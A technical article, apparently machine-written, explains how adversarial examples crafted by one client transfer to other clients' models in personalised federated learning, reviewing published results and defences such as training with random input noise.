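# Input noise, trace regularisation and parameter sensitivity as defences against transferred attacks in personalised federated learning

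## Personalised federated learning and attacks from a fellow client

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each party, called a *client*, trains on its own data and exchanges model parameters with a central server instead of the data. In personalised federated learning, each client fits its own *personalised model* to its data with help from the shared training. Typical clients are hospitals whose scanners produce different-looking images and phone users who type differently.

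The clients train their models jointly, so the models resemble one another. A malicious client can search locally for small changes to an input that make its own model err, then send the altered input to another client, whose model may err too. Fan and Chen (2026), in *Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, report that the common personalised methods are more vulnerable to such attacks than centralised learning is. As a defence, they propose combining random noise on the inputs, a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its input (trace regularisation), and a training term that maximises the model's sensitivity to small changes in its own parameters.

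### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning, along with the algorithm on which most later methods build, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global parameters w. Each chosen client copies w and runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It splits the data into small batches, and for each batch b it takes the step

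w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

where ℓ is the loss (a number that is large when the predictions are bad) and η is the step size. After a set number of passes through its data, client k returns its changed parameters w_k. The server then forms the weighted average

w_new = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k

in which n_k is the number of training examples on client k and n is the total. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The next round starts from w_new.

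Averaging two neural networks may not produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images, starting from different random parameters, and their average performed poorly. When both networks started from the same random parameters, the average had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging depends on this effect, since all clients in a round start from the same w. The common start also keeps the clients' models close together, which an attacker can exploit.

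### Where a single model fails

If the training examples were divided among the clients at random, each client's average loss would, in expectation, equal the loss over all the data, and a model that was good overall would be good for every client. Real clients rarely have such random samples, since one person's photographs or messages are not representative of everyone's. Data whose distribution differs from client to client is called *non-IID*, short for "not independent and identically distributed".

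Clients' data can differ in the labels, as when one client has only pictures of cats and dogs and another has only pictures of ships and lorries. The data can also differ in the inputs while the labels stay much the same. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hospitals that treat a similar mix of cancers but use different imaging machines, so their images vary in contrast and intensity.

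Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, consider a linear model in which all clients share one way of turning an input into a few features, and each client has its own weight vector for turning those features into an answer. The best single model uses the average of the weight vectors, and its error grows as the clients' vectors get further from that average. If two clients have opposite vectors, the average is zero and the shared model is useless to both.

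Collins and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients so that each had images from only two classes. The single FedAvg model reached an average accuracy of 42.65% on the clients' own test data, while models that the clients trained alone reached 89.79%. The local models had an easier task because each had to distinguish only two classes instead of ten, but those two classes are all that each client needs.

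Training alone is not a general solution either, because it makes no use of other clients' data. When Collins and colleagues divided the same photographs among 1,000 clients, each client had 50 training images instead of 500, and the accuracy of training alone fell to 78.30%. Personalised methods try to let each client benefit from the others' data without requiring them all to use the same model.

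### Sharing the whole model, or only some layers

One family of methods shares all the parameters and lets each client adapt the result. The plainest version is fine-tuning: the clients train a global model together, and afterwards each client continues training it for a while on its own data. Ditto, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Ditto*, keeps two models on each client from the start. One is the client's copy of the global model, which takes part in the averaging as usual. The other is a personalised model v, which the client trains to minimise

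F_k(v) + (λ/2) ‖v − w‖²

where F_k is the loss on client k's own data. The second term is a penalty on the distance from the global model, and λ sets its strength. With λ = 0 the client trains alone; as λ grows without limit, v becomes the global model. In practice the client takes repeated steps v ← v − η(∇F_k(v) + λ(v − w)) alongside the ordinary federated rounds. It sends the server only the change to its global copy and keeps v to itself.

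The other family shares only part of the network. In FedRep, the method of Collins and colleagues, clients share the *representation*, the layers that turn an input into features, and each client keeps a private *head*, the last layer or layers that turn features into a class. A chosen client first trains its head with the representation fixed, then trains the representation with the new head in place, and returns only the representation for averaging. FedBN instead averages everything except the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard range and stay on each client. Those layers absorb much of the difference between scanners, so the remaining parameters serve more similar functions across clients and averaging harms them less.

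Collins and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same data splits. The figures are average accuracies in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 clients, 2 classes each | CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients, 2 classes each | CIFAR-100, 100 clients, 20 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 89.79 | 78.30 | 41.29 |
| FedAvg, one global model | 42.65 | 44.31 | 31.97 |
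| FedAvg, then fine-tuning of the head | 87.65 | 82.04 | 55.44 |
| Ditto | 85.39 | 80.36 | 56.34 |
| FedRep | 87.70 | 83.27 | 56.10 |

The left-hand column shows that with 500 images and only two classes, a client does slightly better alone than with any of the personalised methods. Collaboration helps when data is scarce or the task is harder. On CIFAR-100, it adds about 15 percentage points to what a client achieves alone. Any proposal to leave the federation for security has to weigh the loss of that improvement against the security gained.

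The methods also differ in what they keep private. Under FedRep, a client has exact copies of all its peers' layers except their heads, and under FedBN, all except their normalisation layers. Under Ditto, a peer's personalised model may differ from the client's own in every parameter, but the penalty keeps all the personalised models close to a global model that every participating client receives.

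### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, no coordinate of the input (for an image, no pixel value) may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε.

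To find a damaging change, the attacker uses the *input gradient* g = ∇ₓL(x, y), the derivative of the loss with respect to the input x, where y is the correct label. In training, the gradient with respect to the parameters tells the client how to lower the loss. Here the parameters stay fixed and the attacker alters the input to raise it. For a small change δ the loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · δ

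and under an L∞ budget the right-hand side is largest when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so the attack depends on the entry's direction but not its size. The attack needs only one gradient computation.

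The straight-line approximation gets worse as the input moves away from x. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

The operation Π moves the result back inside the budget around the original x whenever a step has left it. For an L∞ budget, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10, running PGD for ten steps with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value of a pixel move by at most 8 on its scale from 0 to 255.

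In a *white-box attack*, the attacker computes these gradients on the model it wants to fool, the *victim model*. An attacker without that access can use a *transfer-based attack*, which computes the gradients on another model, the *surrogate*, and uses the result against the victim model. This often works because models that have learned the same task from similar data tend to react to similar changes.

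### A client that behaves until training is over

In personalised federated learning, the attacker starts with a good surrogate, its own personalised model. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan et al., 2023) calls this threat an "internal evasion attack" and illustrates it with spam filters. Several mail users train filters together. One of them takes part honestly and receives a working filter like everyone else. Later it alters a spam message until its own filter lets the message through, then sends it to the other users. The attacker computes everything on its own machine after training, so neither the server nor the other clients could have noticed anything odd during training.

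The attacker knows the task, the network's architecture, whatever parameters the method shares, its own data and its own private parameters. It does not know the victims' data or their private parameters, which are the heads in FedRep, the normalisation layers in FedBN and all of v in Ditto. The basic form of the attack does not require querying a victim's model. Kim and colleagues place this attacker between two simpler cases. Under FedAvg, all clients hold the same model, so any client can mount a white-box attack on any other. If the clients train alone and share nothing, the attacker faces a black box. Personalised training gives it partial knowledge, a "grey box". Their experiments used FedEM, which trains several models jointly and gives each client its own weighted mixture of them.

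Other papers assume weaker or stronger attackers, so their results do not carry over without adjustment. Li, Gao and Wang assume that malicious clients have their own training data but cannot access the shared model, and so must train a surrogate from scratch. They argue that this is realistic for applications like Google's phone keyboard, where the model sits inside an app and a user would have to break the app's protection to extract it. This is a fair argument for consumer phones, but it is less convincing when the clients are hospitals that run the training on their own servers. *Lorica* (2025), a framework for personalised adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), assumes a stronger attacker with full access to the deployed model's parameters, which amounts to a white-box attack.

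Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, study a setting closer to the spam-filter case. Their attacker is a present or former client that crafts its inputs on its own local model, and one such client is enough to mount the attack. They call the setting black-box when they define the threat but grey-box when they describe the experiments, so it is worth checking what the attacker has access to before relying on either label.

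None of these attackers tampers with training, but most older work on security in federated learning concerns attackers who do. In a *poisoning attack*, malicious clients corrupt the shared model. *Ditto* tests three common forms: training on wrong labels, sending random parameters to the server, and scaling up a harmful update until it dominates the average. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker trains a hidden rule into the model, so that the model misbehaves only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that personalised federated learning may be immune to backdoors, and examines how far that immunity extends.

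Even complete immunity to backdoors would not be enough to protect clients from transferred attacks. Defences against poisoning typically inspect the updates that clients send and discard or damp those that look abnormal, but an attacker who trains honestly sends normal updates. Xiong and colleagues note that work on poisoning often assumes the attacker controls 10% to 25% of all clients, which they estimate would mean more than ten million users of a keyboard app like Google's. A transfer-based attack needs only one client and a way to get an input to the victim.

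### How much of the attack reaches the victim

A short calculation shows what decides whether such an attack works. Let g_a be the input gradient of the attacker's model at the input x and g_v that of the victim's model at the same input. The attacker cannot compute g_v. It applies the sign attack to its own model and obtains the change δ = ε · sign(g_a). The victim's loss responds to this change through the victim's own gradient:

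L_v(x + δ, y) − L_v(x, y) ≈ g_v · δ = ε g_v · sign(g_a)

With full access to the victim's model, the attacker would use sign(g_v) instead. Each product in the sum would then be positive, and the gain would be ε‖g_v‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g_v. To first order, this is the largest gain possible within the same L∞ limit.

Take an input with only three coordinates, with g_v = (2, −1, 0.5), g_a = (1.5, −0.2, −0.4) and ε = 0.03. The signs of g_a are (+1, −1, −1), so the transferred attack raises the victim's loss by

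0.03 × (2 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.075

while the white-box attack raises it by

0.03 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.105

The attacker has the wrong sign in one coordinate of three and still gets about 71% of the white-box gain, because the victim's gradient is small in that coordinate. If the wrong sign had been in the first coordinate instead, the sum would have been −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the attack would have slightly lowered the victim's loss. The attacker's second entry, −0.2, is far too small in magnitude, but this makes no difference because only its sign enters the calculation. The sizes of two models' gradient entries can therefore differ considerably without protecting either model from attacks computed on the other.

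Under an L2 budget the result separates neatly into factors. The best change for the attacker is then ε g_a/‖g_a‖₂, which points along its own gradient with length ε, and the victim's loss rises by about

ε ‖g_v‖₂ cos(g_v, g_a)

The last factor, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, is the *gradient alignment*. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when a change that raises one model's loss lowers the other's. In the example it is about 0.84. The effect of the sign attack doesn't factor exactly in this way, but it also depends on the size of the victim's gradient and on how well its signs agree with those of the attacker's gradient in the coordinates where the victim's gradient is largest.

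The formula is a first-order approximation and holds for small ε. PGD recomputes the gradient at each small step, so the approximation applies to each step separately, and two models whose gradients agree at x may disagree a few steps away. A higher loss causes an error only if the input crosses into the region of another class. An input that the victim classifies with a wide margin may keep its label despite the higher loss.

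Xiong and colleagues instead consider the models' parameters. If the loss changes by at most a constant times the change in the parameters, then the attacker's and victim's losses on the same adversarial example differ by at most that constant times the distance between the two models' parameters. Two models with nearly equal parameters must therefore share their adversarial examples. In Ditto, a large λ makes the parameters nearly equal by pulling every personalised model towards the same w. However, attacks can also transfer between models whose parameters are far apart, if their input gradients are well aligned.

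A defence can change the size of the victim's input gradient or its alignment with the attacker's gradient, but it cannot control ε or what the attacker does with its own model. A smaller gradient lowers the first-order gain of every attacker, including one with full access to the victim's model. Lower alignment helps only against attackers who must use a different model, which in a personalised federation are the other clients.

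## Measuring how well attacks transfer between clients

The gradient formula gives the first-order effect of one change on one victim. It doesn't tell an operator how often attacks succeed across a whole federation, because that also depends on the victims' margins and on what happens over many attack steps. For that, the operator has to run the attacks. In a simulation, or with the clients' consent, one tester can play every client in turn:

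1. Train the federation as for deployment, then freeze each client's personalised model.
2. For each client, craft adversarial examples on that client's model alone, with a fixed attack and perturbation budget.
3. Run the examples through every other client's model and record how often each victim errs.
4. Enter the results in a table with one row per attacker and one column per victim.

An evaluation with 40 clients covers 1,560 ordered pairs of attacker and victim, but it requires crafting only 40 sets of adversarial examples, which is the step that takes most of the compute.

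Here is an invented table for three hospitals. Each entry is the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| | Victim A | Victim B | Victim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 98 | 62 | 20 |
| Attacker B | 58 | 97 | 24 |
| Attacker C | 35 | 41 | 99 |

The diagonal entries are the white-box baseline, because each hospital is attacking its own model. If they were low, the attack itself would be weak or faulty, and low values elsewhere would not be evidence of safety. The other six entries average 40%, but they differ greatly between hospitals. Attacks from hospital A succeed against hospital B 62% of the time, while attacks from other hospitals succeed against hospital C at most 24% of the time. A malicious client can choose its victim, so the highest entry in each column matters at least as much as the mean.

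The table may also be asymmetric. A's attacks fool C 20% of the time, while C's attacks fool A 35% of the time. The first-order formula for an L2 budget uses the cosine between the two gradients, which is the same in both directions, and the length of the victim's gradient, which can differ. Hospital C may be fooled less often simply because its model has a flatter loss or wider margins than A's.

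A second table, for the same clients trained only locally on the same data, shows how much transfer would remain without federation. To compare the federation with centralised training, the tester needs two centrally trained models, one to craft the attacks on and one to test them against. The attack, its number of steps, the budget and the scale of the pixel values must stay fixed throughout. Published work varies in this respect. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, find no standard framework for evaluating transfer-based attacks and warn that this may bias assessments.

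### Which inputs count

Counting every misclassification as a successful attack makes a federation look more exposed than it is, because some errors would occur without the attack. A victim trained only on cats and dogs, for example, misclassifies a picture of a ship whether or not anyone has altered it. Such errors are common in non-IID federations. If each client holds two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, chosen at random, two clients have no class in common in 28 of 45 cases, or about 62%. In those cases, the victim would misclassify all of the attacker's images even without an attack.

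The remedy is to count only inputs that the victim classified correctly in their original form. Li and colleagues, whose attacker holds some clients' data but not the shared model, do this with a measure called the *transfer rate*. They keep the inputs that both the surrogate and the victim classified correctly before the attack and on which the attack then fooled the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of these inputs on which the altered version also fools the victim. Suppose both models correctly classify the same 850 of 1,000 test images, and the attack fools the surrogate on 800 of those. If it also fools the victim on 600 of the 800, the transfer rate is 75%.

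Counting only examples that fool the surrogate suits a careful attacker, who can check each example on its own model and send only those that work. However, the resulting rate leaves out attempts that fail on the surrogate. An operator who wants to know how often an arbitrary attempt succeeds should also report the success rate over all inputs that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

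Many papers report only the victim's accuracy on the altered inputs. That is a fair summary when all the models are about equally accurate on the original inputs, but not when one of them already got most of those wrong.

### Three influences on transfer

Attacks can have the same average success rate in two federations for different reasons, so a defence that helps one federation may do little for the other. Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues both draw on the usual account of the causes, from Demontis, Melis and colleagues. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies three influences.

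Two of them, the size of the victim's input gradient and the gradient alignment, are already in the first-order formula. Under an L2 budget, the formula is the white-box gain, ε‖g_v‖₂, multiplied by the cosine between the gradients. For a given ε, the size of the victim's gradient therefore determines the white-box damage, and the alignment is the fraction of that damage that remains after transfer.

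The third influence is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a fixed input would change if the surrogate were retrained many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. If it varies widely, the loss around that input depends heavily on the particular sample, and an attack that increases this loss may reach a peak that no other model has. A surrogate whose loss varies little is a better guide to other models, so attacks crafted on it transfer more reliably.

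This third influence directly affects federations. A client that trains alone on 50 images has a highly variable surrogate. In a federation, the same client receives layers that all the participants helped to train, which should make its loss depend less on its own few images. This shared training makes the client's model more accurate, but may also make it more useful for crafting attacks on other clients.

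A tester can estimate all three quantities on the filtered inputs. The tester needs only the victim's model to compute the gradient norm, and one gradient each from the victim and the surrogate to compute the cosine. Variability takes more work to estimate because the tester has to retrain the surrogate on several resampled datasets and compute the variance of its loss.

Li and colleagues cite both the original paper and a later one, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), to support the finding that similar gradients and a less variable loss make transfer more likely. Kim and colleagues tested the role of alignment in federations, and the order of their results fits this account.

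### Federated, local and personalised models without defences

Kim and colleagues had every client attack every other client in three kinds of undefended system: FedAvg, purely local training, and FedEM, a personalised method that gives each client its own mixture of jointly trained models. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and a set of news articles that the models classified as genuine or fake. They divided the data unevenly among 40 clients, or 50 for CIFAR-100. The attack was PGD with ten steps and an L2 budget of 4.5.

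They also tested an outside attacker, who trains a separate FedAvg model from a different random seed and uses it to craft the examples. The accuracies below are their averages over clients, in per cent. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of clean accuracy that the internal attack removes.

| Data and method | Clean | Under internal attack | Under external attack | Share of clean accuracy lost to internal attack |
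|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 93 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, local | 38 | 33 | 38 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, FedEM | 76 | 13 | 21 | 83 |
| CelebA, FedAvg | 78 | 0 | 13 | 100 |
| CelebA, local | 61 | 37 | 34 | 39 |
| CelebA, FedEM | 81 | 13 | 26 | 84 |
| Fake news, FedAvg | 61 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Fake news, local | 79 | 23 | 48 | 71 |
| Fake news, FedEM | 76 | 26 | 48 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100, FedAvg | 31 | 1 | 2 | 97 |
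| CIFAR-100, local | 29 | 4 | 2 | 86 |
| CIFAR-100, FedEM | 34 | 3 | 2 | 91 |

FedAvg fails almost completely against insiders because every attack is a white-box attack. Kim and colleagues interpret the other rows as a trade-off in which federation increases both accuracy and exposure to attacks, with personalisation in between. The CIFAR-10 results fit this interpretation well. FedEM doubles the accuracy of local training, from 38% to 76%, but insider attacks then reduce it by about five-sixths.

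The trade-off is less clear on the other datasets. On the news articles, training alone is slightly more accurate than FedEM and about as vulnerable, so choosing between them involves little trade-off. On CIFAR-100, all three methods lose nearly all their accuracy under attack, even though the local clients shared nothing during training. Either attacks transfer well between these separately trained models, or the victims already misclassified many of the attackers' images before the attack. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's data and attacked accuracy on the attacker's data, and do not report limiting the test to inputs that the victim classified correctly before the attack. For the same reason, the last column is only a rough guide.

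Accuracy also differs between clients, which the averages don't show. For FedEM on CelebA, accuracy under internal attack has a mean of 13% and a standard deviation of 20 points across clients. Some clients must therefore have accuracy well above the mean, and many must be close to zero.

Being an insider helps the attacker, though how much depends on the task. Against FedEM, the insider lowers the victim's accuracy further than the outsider does, by 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CelebA and 22 on the news articles. The outsider in this comparison has a model from a complete federated training run. A real outsider with less data or a different architecture would probably do worse.

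To explain the differences, Kim and colleagues compared the clients' models directly on CIFAR-10. Their first measure, which they call gradient alignment, runs opposite to cosine similarity, so zero means that the gradients agree fully. It was 0 for FedAvg, 0.78 for FedEM and 1.31 for local training. The models' resistance to internal attacks increased in the same order.

Their second measure is the *inter-boundary distance*. They take an input that both models classify correctly, move it in a chosen direction, and measure how far it goes before each model's prediction changes. The inter-boundary distance is the absolute difference between these two lengths. It averaged 0 for FedAvg, 4.48 for FedEM and 24.0 for local training in the direction of an adversarial example. For FedEM, it averaged 6.82 in the direction of the nearest input of a different class. On average, FedEM's clients are therefore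 more alike in the directions an attacker uses than in the directions that separate ordinary images, although the spread between clients is larger than the difference between these two averages.

Anything that makes the clients' models differ more should therefore reduce transfer, and two further experiments support this. When each client continued training the FedAvg model on its own data, resistance to internal attacks rose steadily, but accuracy eventually fell because the clients' models overfitted. When Kim and colleagues made the data more similar across clients, FedEM became less resistant.

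Tests on FedEM may nevertheless overstate how much personalisation protects clients. FedEM's clients all receive the same three component models from the server and differ only in how they weight them. An insider therefore lacks only the victim's weighting, and could craft examples that work under many weightings. Kim and colleagues tried something close to this by combining the attacks of up to three clients with different data, and the success rate against FedEM rose with the number of attackers.

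*FedProx and the distance between models.* Xiong and colleagues found much less protection in heterogeneous data. They used FedProx, a variant of FedAvg in which each client's training loss includes a penalty, of strength μ, on the distance from the current global model. The clients' local models then differ, but not by much. Their analysis follows that difference through one round. Let d be the distance between the attacker's and the victim's parameters. It is zero when the round begins, because both start from the global model, and each local step can increase it to at most

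d_new ≤ (1 − ημ + ηγ) d + η G Σ_c |p_V(c) − p_A(c)|

Here η is the step size, γ limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters change, G is the largest gradient, and p_V(c) and p_A(c) are the shares of class c in the victim's and the attacker's data. A stronger pull μ keeps the models closer together, while they can drift further apart if the clients' class shares differ more or they take more local steps.

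The inequality sets only a ceiling on the distance, so two clients with very different data may still end up with similar models. In the experiments the expected tendency did appear: attacks succeeded less often as the parameter distance grew. The gap between the two clients' losses on the same adversarial example also grew with the difference in their labels, with rank correlations above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. (Xiong and colleagues call this gap "transferability", so in their usage a larger value means *less* transfer.)

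In practice, the tendency did not protect clients. On CIFAR-10, one undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.49% with identically distributed data and 87.01% with non-IID data, but its accuracy under attack was below 1% in both cases. The same happened with a second architecture and with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Four attacks, each with 100 steps, all gave this result.

The 13% that FedEM kept in the study by Kim and colleagues may be partly due to the weaker ten-step attack and to clients that differ more than they do under FedProx. The attack budgets also differ. Xiong and colleagues allowed a change of 8/255 per colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the whole change has an L2 length of at most about 1.74 if the values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, Kim and colleagues' budget of 4.5 is about 2.6 times as large. The comparison would change if they rescaled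 their images before the attack, as is common, so robustness figures should be reported with the scale of the inputs.

### Whether federation raises or lowers transfer

None of these experiments compares personalised federated learning with centralised training under the same transferred attack. Fan and Chen do, and report that commonly used personalised methods are more vulnerable. They support this with a theoretical analysis and tests on several datasets, in which the accuracy of various personalised methods dropped significantly. They call their work the first systematic study of adversarial threats in personalised federated learning, although Kim and colleagues had measured one personalised method in detail four years earlier.

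Fan and Chen measure exposure by *attack deviation*. A public listing of their results gives average values of 3.84 on CIFAR-10, 1.87 on CIFAR-100 and 2.34 on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The listing doesn't define the measure, give its unit or indicate whether a higher value means more exposure or less, so the numbers can't be converted into success rates or compared with those of Kim and colleagues.

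Li and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their experiments federated models resist transferred attacks *better* than centralised ones, and they credit the scattering of the data, its heterogeneity and the averaging of updates. Fan and Chen study malicious clients that use their own local models. Li and colleagues mostly study an attacker with a centrally trained surrogate. That difference could produce the conflict by itself, and Li and colleagues have the data to check it, because they also crafted attacks on federated models. These are their transfer rates in per cent, for models that they stopped training at equal clean accuracy:

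| Surrogate → victim | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, small CNN | ImageNet200, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised → centralised | 91.48 | 68.19 | 83.13 |
| Centralised → federated | 71.94 | 56.59 | 54.00 |
| Federated → centralised | 97.67 | 71.84 | 86.74 |
| Federated → federated | 99.83 | 76.32 | 95.60 |

ResNet50 is a standard deep network, the CNN is a much smaller one, and ImageNet200 is a larger collection of photographs. The claim that federation protects is based on the first two rows, where an attacker with a centralised surrogate does 12 to 29 percentage points worse against a federated victim than against a centralised one. The fourth row, where the attacker's surrogate comes from federated training, has the highest rates in the table. In every column, a federation attacked with a federated surrogate is more exposed than a centralised system attacked with a centralised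 surrogate.

The two papers need not contradict each other. Federated training produces models that differ from centrally trained ones, which hinders an attacker whose surrogate was trained centrally. But it also produces models that resemble one another, which helps a malicious client that uses its own model as the surrogate.

An attacker who never sees the shared parameters can partly compensate by training a surrogate in a similar way to the victim's model. When Li and colleagues trained the surrogate centrally on data from a growing number of clients, the transfer rate against the federated ResNet50 rose to a peak and then declined. When they split the same data and trained the surrogate by federated averaging, the rate kept rising and reached 99%. The attacker did not need to know how the victim's data had been divided, since a surrogate trained on a different random division did about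 as well.

The comparison with centralised learning also depends on whether every user downloads the central model or it stays on a server. If users download it, any of them can mount a white-box attack, and no personalised federation could be more exposed than that. Fan and Chen's comparison therefore makes sense only for a centralised model that the attacker does not hold.

Clean accuracy is also part of the baseline. Li and colleagues stopped training early so that the federated and centralised models had the same clean accuracy, about 90% for the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. Under a white-box attack, the matched federated model kept an accuracy of 0.05% and the centralised one 0.01%, a difference too small to matter. With full training, the federated model kept 0.02% and the centralised one 0.40%. On ImageNet200, the federated model had a real advantage, with 13.42% against 3.68%. An operator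 who deploys fully trained models should repeat the comparison at full accuracy before relying on it.

The choice of metric explains little of the dispute. Li and colleagues also report the victims' plain accuracy on the altered inputs, which ranks the four combinations in the same order as the transfer rate in each column. This agreement is expected when all the models have similar clean accuracy, but not in a comparison like the one between FedEM and local training, where one model is twice as accurate as the other.

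To study the separate causes, they varied the number of clients, the unevenness of the data and the number of clients averaged per round, always attacking with centrally trained surrogates. Transfer fell as more clients joined the average, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.83. It rose as each client received more classes, which made the data less heterogeneous. A second way of controlling heterogeneity gave a clear relation for the ResNet50 (0.59) but almost none for the small CNN (0.07). These results show that a federated victim moves away from a *centralised* surrogate, but they do not establish whether it also moves away from its fellow clients. More averaging could well bring the clients closer together.

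Li and colleagues' theory does not settle the matter either. They derive a lower bound on the expected gradient alignment and show that the bound is smaller for federated training, but a smaller lower bound does not imply that the alignment itself is smaller. The derivation also assumes that a model's input gradient is a scalar multiple of its parameter vector, which is true for logistic regression but not for deep networks.

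Even if the bound is accepted, it supports the conclusion only under some settings. Its denominator contains the term 8(E − 1)²G² + 4E²G²/K, where E is the number of local steps between averages and K is the number of clients averaged. Centralised training corresponds to E = K = 1, which gives 4G². Five local steps and ten clients give 138G², so the guaranteed alignment is lower than for centralised training, as the argument requires. One local step and ten clients give only 0.4G², so the guaranteed alignment is higher. Averaging more clients always reduces the term and so raises the guaranteed alignment, but transfer fell in the experiments. Li and colleagues therefore use a second theorem for averaging, but it concerns the average of several models' outputs, whereas federated averaging combines their parameters.

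The federated models in this comparison were also single global models, and most of the experiments divided the data evenly. The gap between insider and outsider should be smaller for personalised clients, since each client's private training moves its model away from the others. Kim and colleagues saw this effect in FedEM, but Xiong and colleagues saw almost no benefit in FedProx. Measuring a method's gain requires a separate transfer table for that method, compared with one for a pair of centralised models trained to the same clean accuracy, with the same filter on the inputs for both.

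## Adding random noise to inputs

A useful defence has to lower the off-diagonal entries of the transfer table without costing much clean accuracy. Random noise on the inputs is the cheapest one to try. Fan and Chen list "stochastic input noise" first among the three parts of their defence. That phrase does not fix the distribution of the noise, its size, or whether clients add it in training, at prediction time or both. In the general form of the technique, which need not match theirs in detail, the noise is Gaussian and a client adds it during training as follows:

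1. For each input x in the batch, draw a vector ξ of the same size as x. Every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the loss on x + ξ, keeping the original label y.
3. Take the usual gradient step on the parameters.

The client draws a new random vector each time it reuses an image, which makes it hard for the network to fit individual images exactly. This happens on the client's machine and doesn't change the format of its messages to the server. The extra work is generating one random vector per image, whereas adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs ten additional gradient computations per batch. Xiong and colleagues call adversarial training the only effective defence against such attacks so far, but they list as drawbacks the computation it requires and its restriction to attacks seen in training.

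σ, like an attack budget, means little without the scale of the inputs. Many training programs rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, then subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.25. Noise with σ = 0.05 added after that division is equivalent to σ = 0.0125 on the scale from 0 to 1. All pixel noise below is given on the scale from 0 to 1.

At prediction time, the client can classify the clean input with the noise-trained model, classify one noisy copy, or classify many noisy copies and take a vote. Using one noisy copy is a poor option because it makes the prediction random, so an attacker can try again after a failure. If an altered input fools the victim on 20% of draws, sending it five times gives a 67% chance of at least one success. A vote over many copies removes most of this randomness and, with some additional statistics, provides a robustness guarantee.

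### What the noise does to the loss

The effect of noise in training follows from expanding the loss one term further than in the first-order attack formula:

L(x + ξ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g · ξ + ½ ξᵀHξ

Here g is the input gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which describes how the loss curves. Now average over the noise. Each entry of ξ has mean zero, so the term g · ξ disappears. Different entries are independent, so the products ξ_i ξ_j also average to zero unless i = j, and ξ_i² averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H is left:

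average of L(x + ξ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + (σ²/2) tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is the total curvature of the loss over all input coordinates. For the loss 3x₁² + x₂², the second derivatives are 6 and 2, so the trace is 8, and noise with σ = 0.1 adds (σ²/2) tr(H) = 0.005 × 8 = 0.04 to the average loss. Minimising the noisy loss therefore favours networks whose loss is less curved around the training data.

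That alone would not protect against attacks, because a loss that rises in a steep straight line has zero curvature and a large gradient. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed why the noise reduces steepness as well. Suppose the network has a single output f(x) and the loss is ½(f(x) − y)². Then

tr(H) = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)² + (f(x) − y) Σ_i ∂²f/∂x_i²

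The first sum is the squared steepness of the output and can't be negative. The second part can have either sign, so a program that minimised this expression directly might drive the whole expression towards minus infinity. But when a network minimises the noisy loss, its output for each input differs from the average label only by an amount of order σ². The error f(x) − y then averages to nearly zero, so the second part is negligible. (Bishop's printed formula mistakenly halves this part, which does not affect his result.) Up to terms of higher order, training with noise therefore gives the same network as training without noise and adding the penalty (σ²/2) Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i)².

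Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss instead, for which Bishop derives a similar penalty. With two classes, let a be the score that the network turns into a probability p. The penalty for one input can then be written as

(σ²/2) p(1 − p) Σ_i (∂a/∂x_i)²

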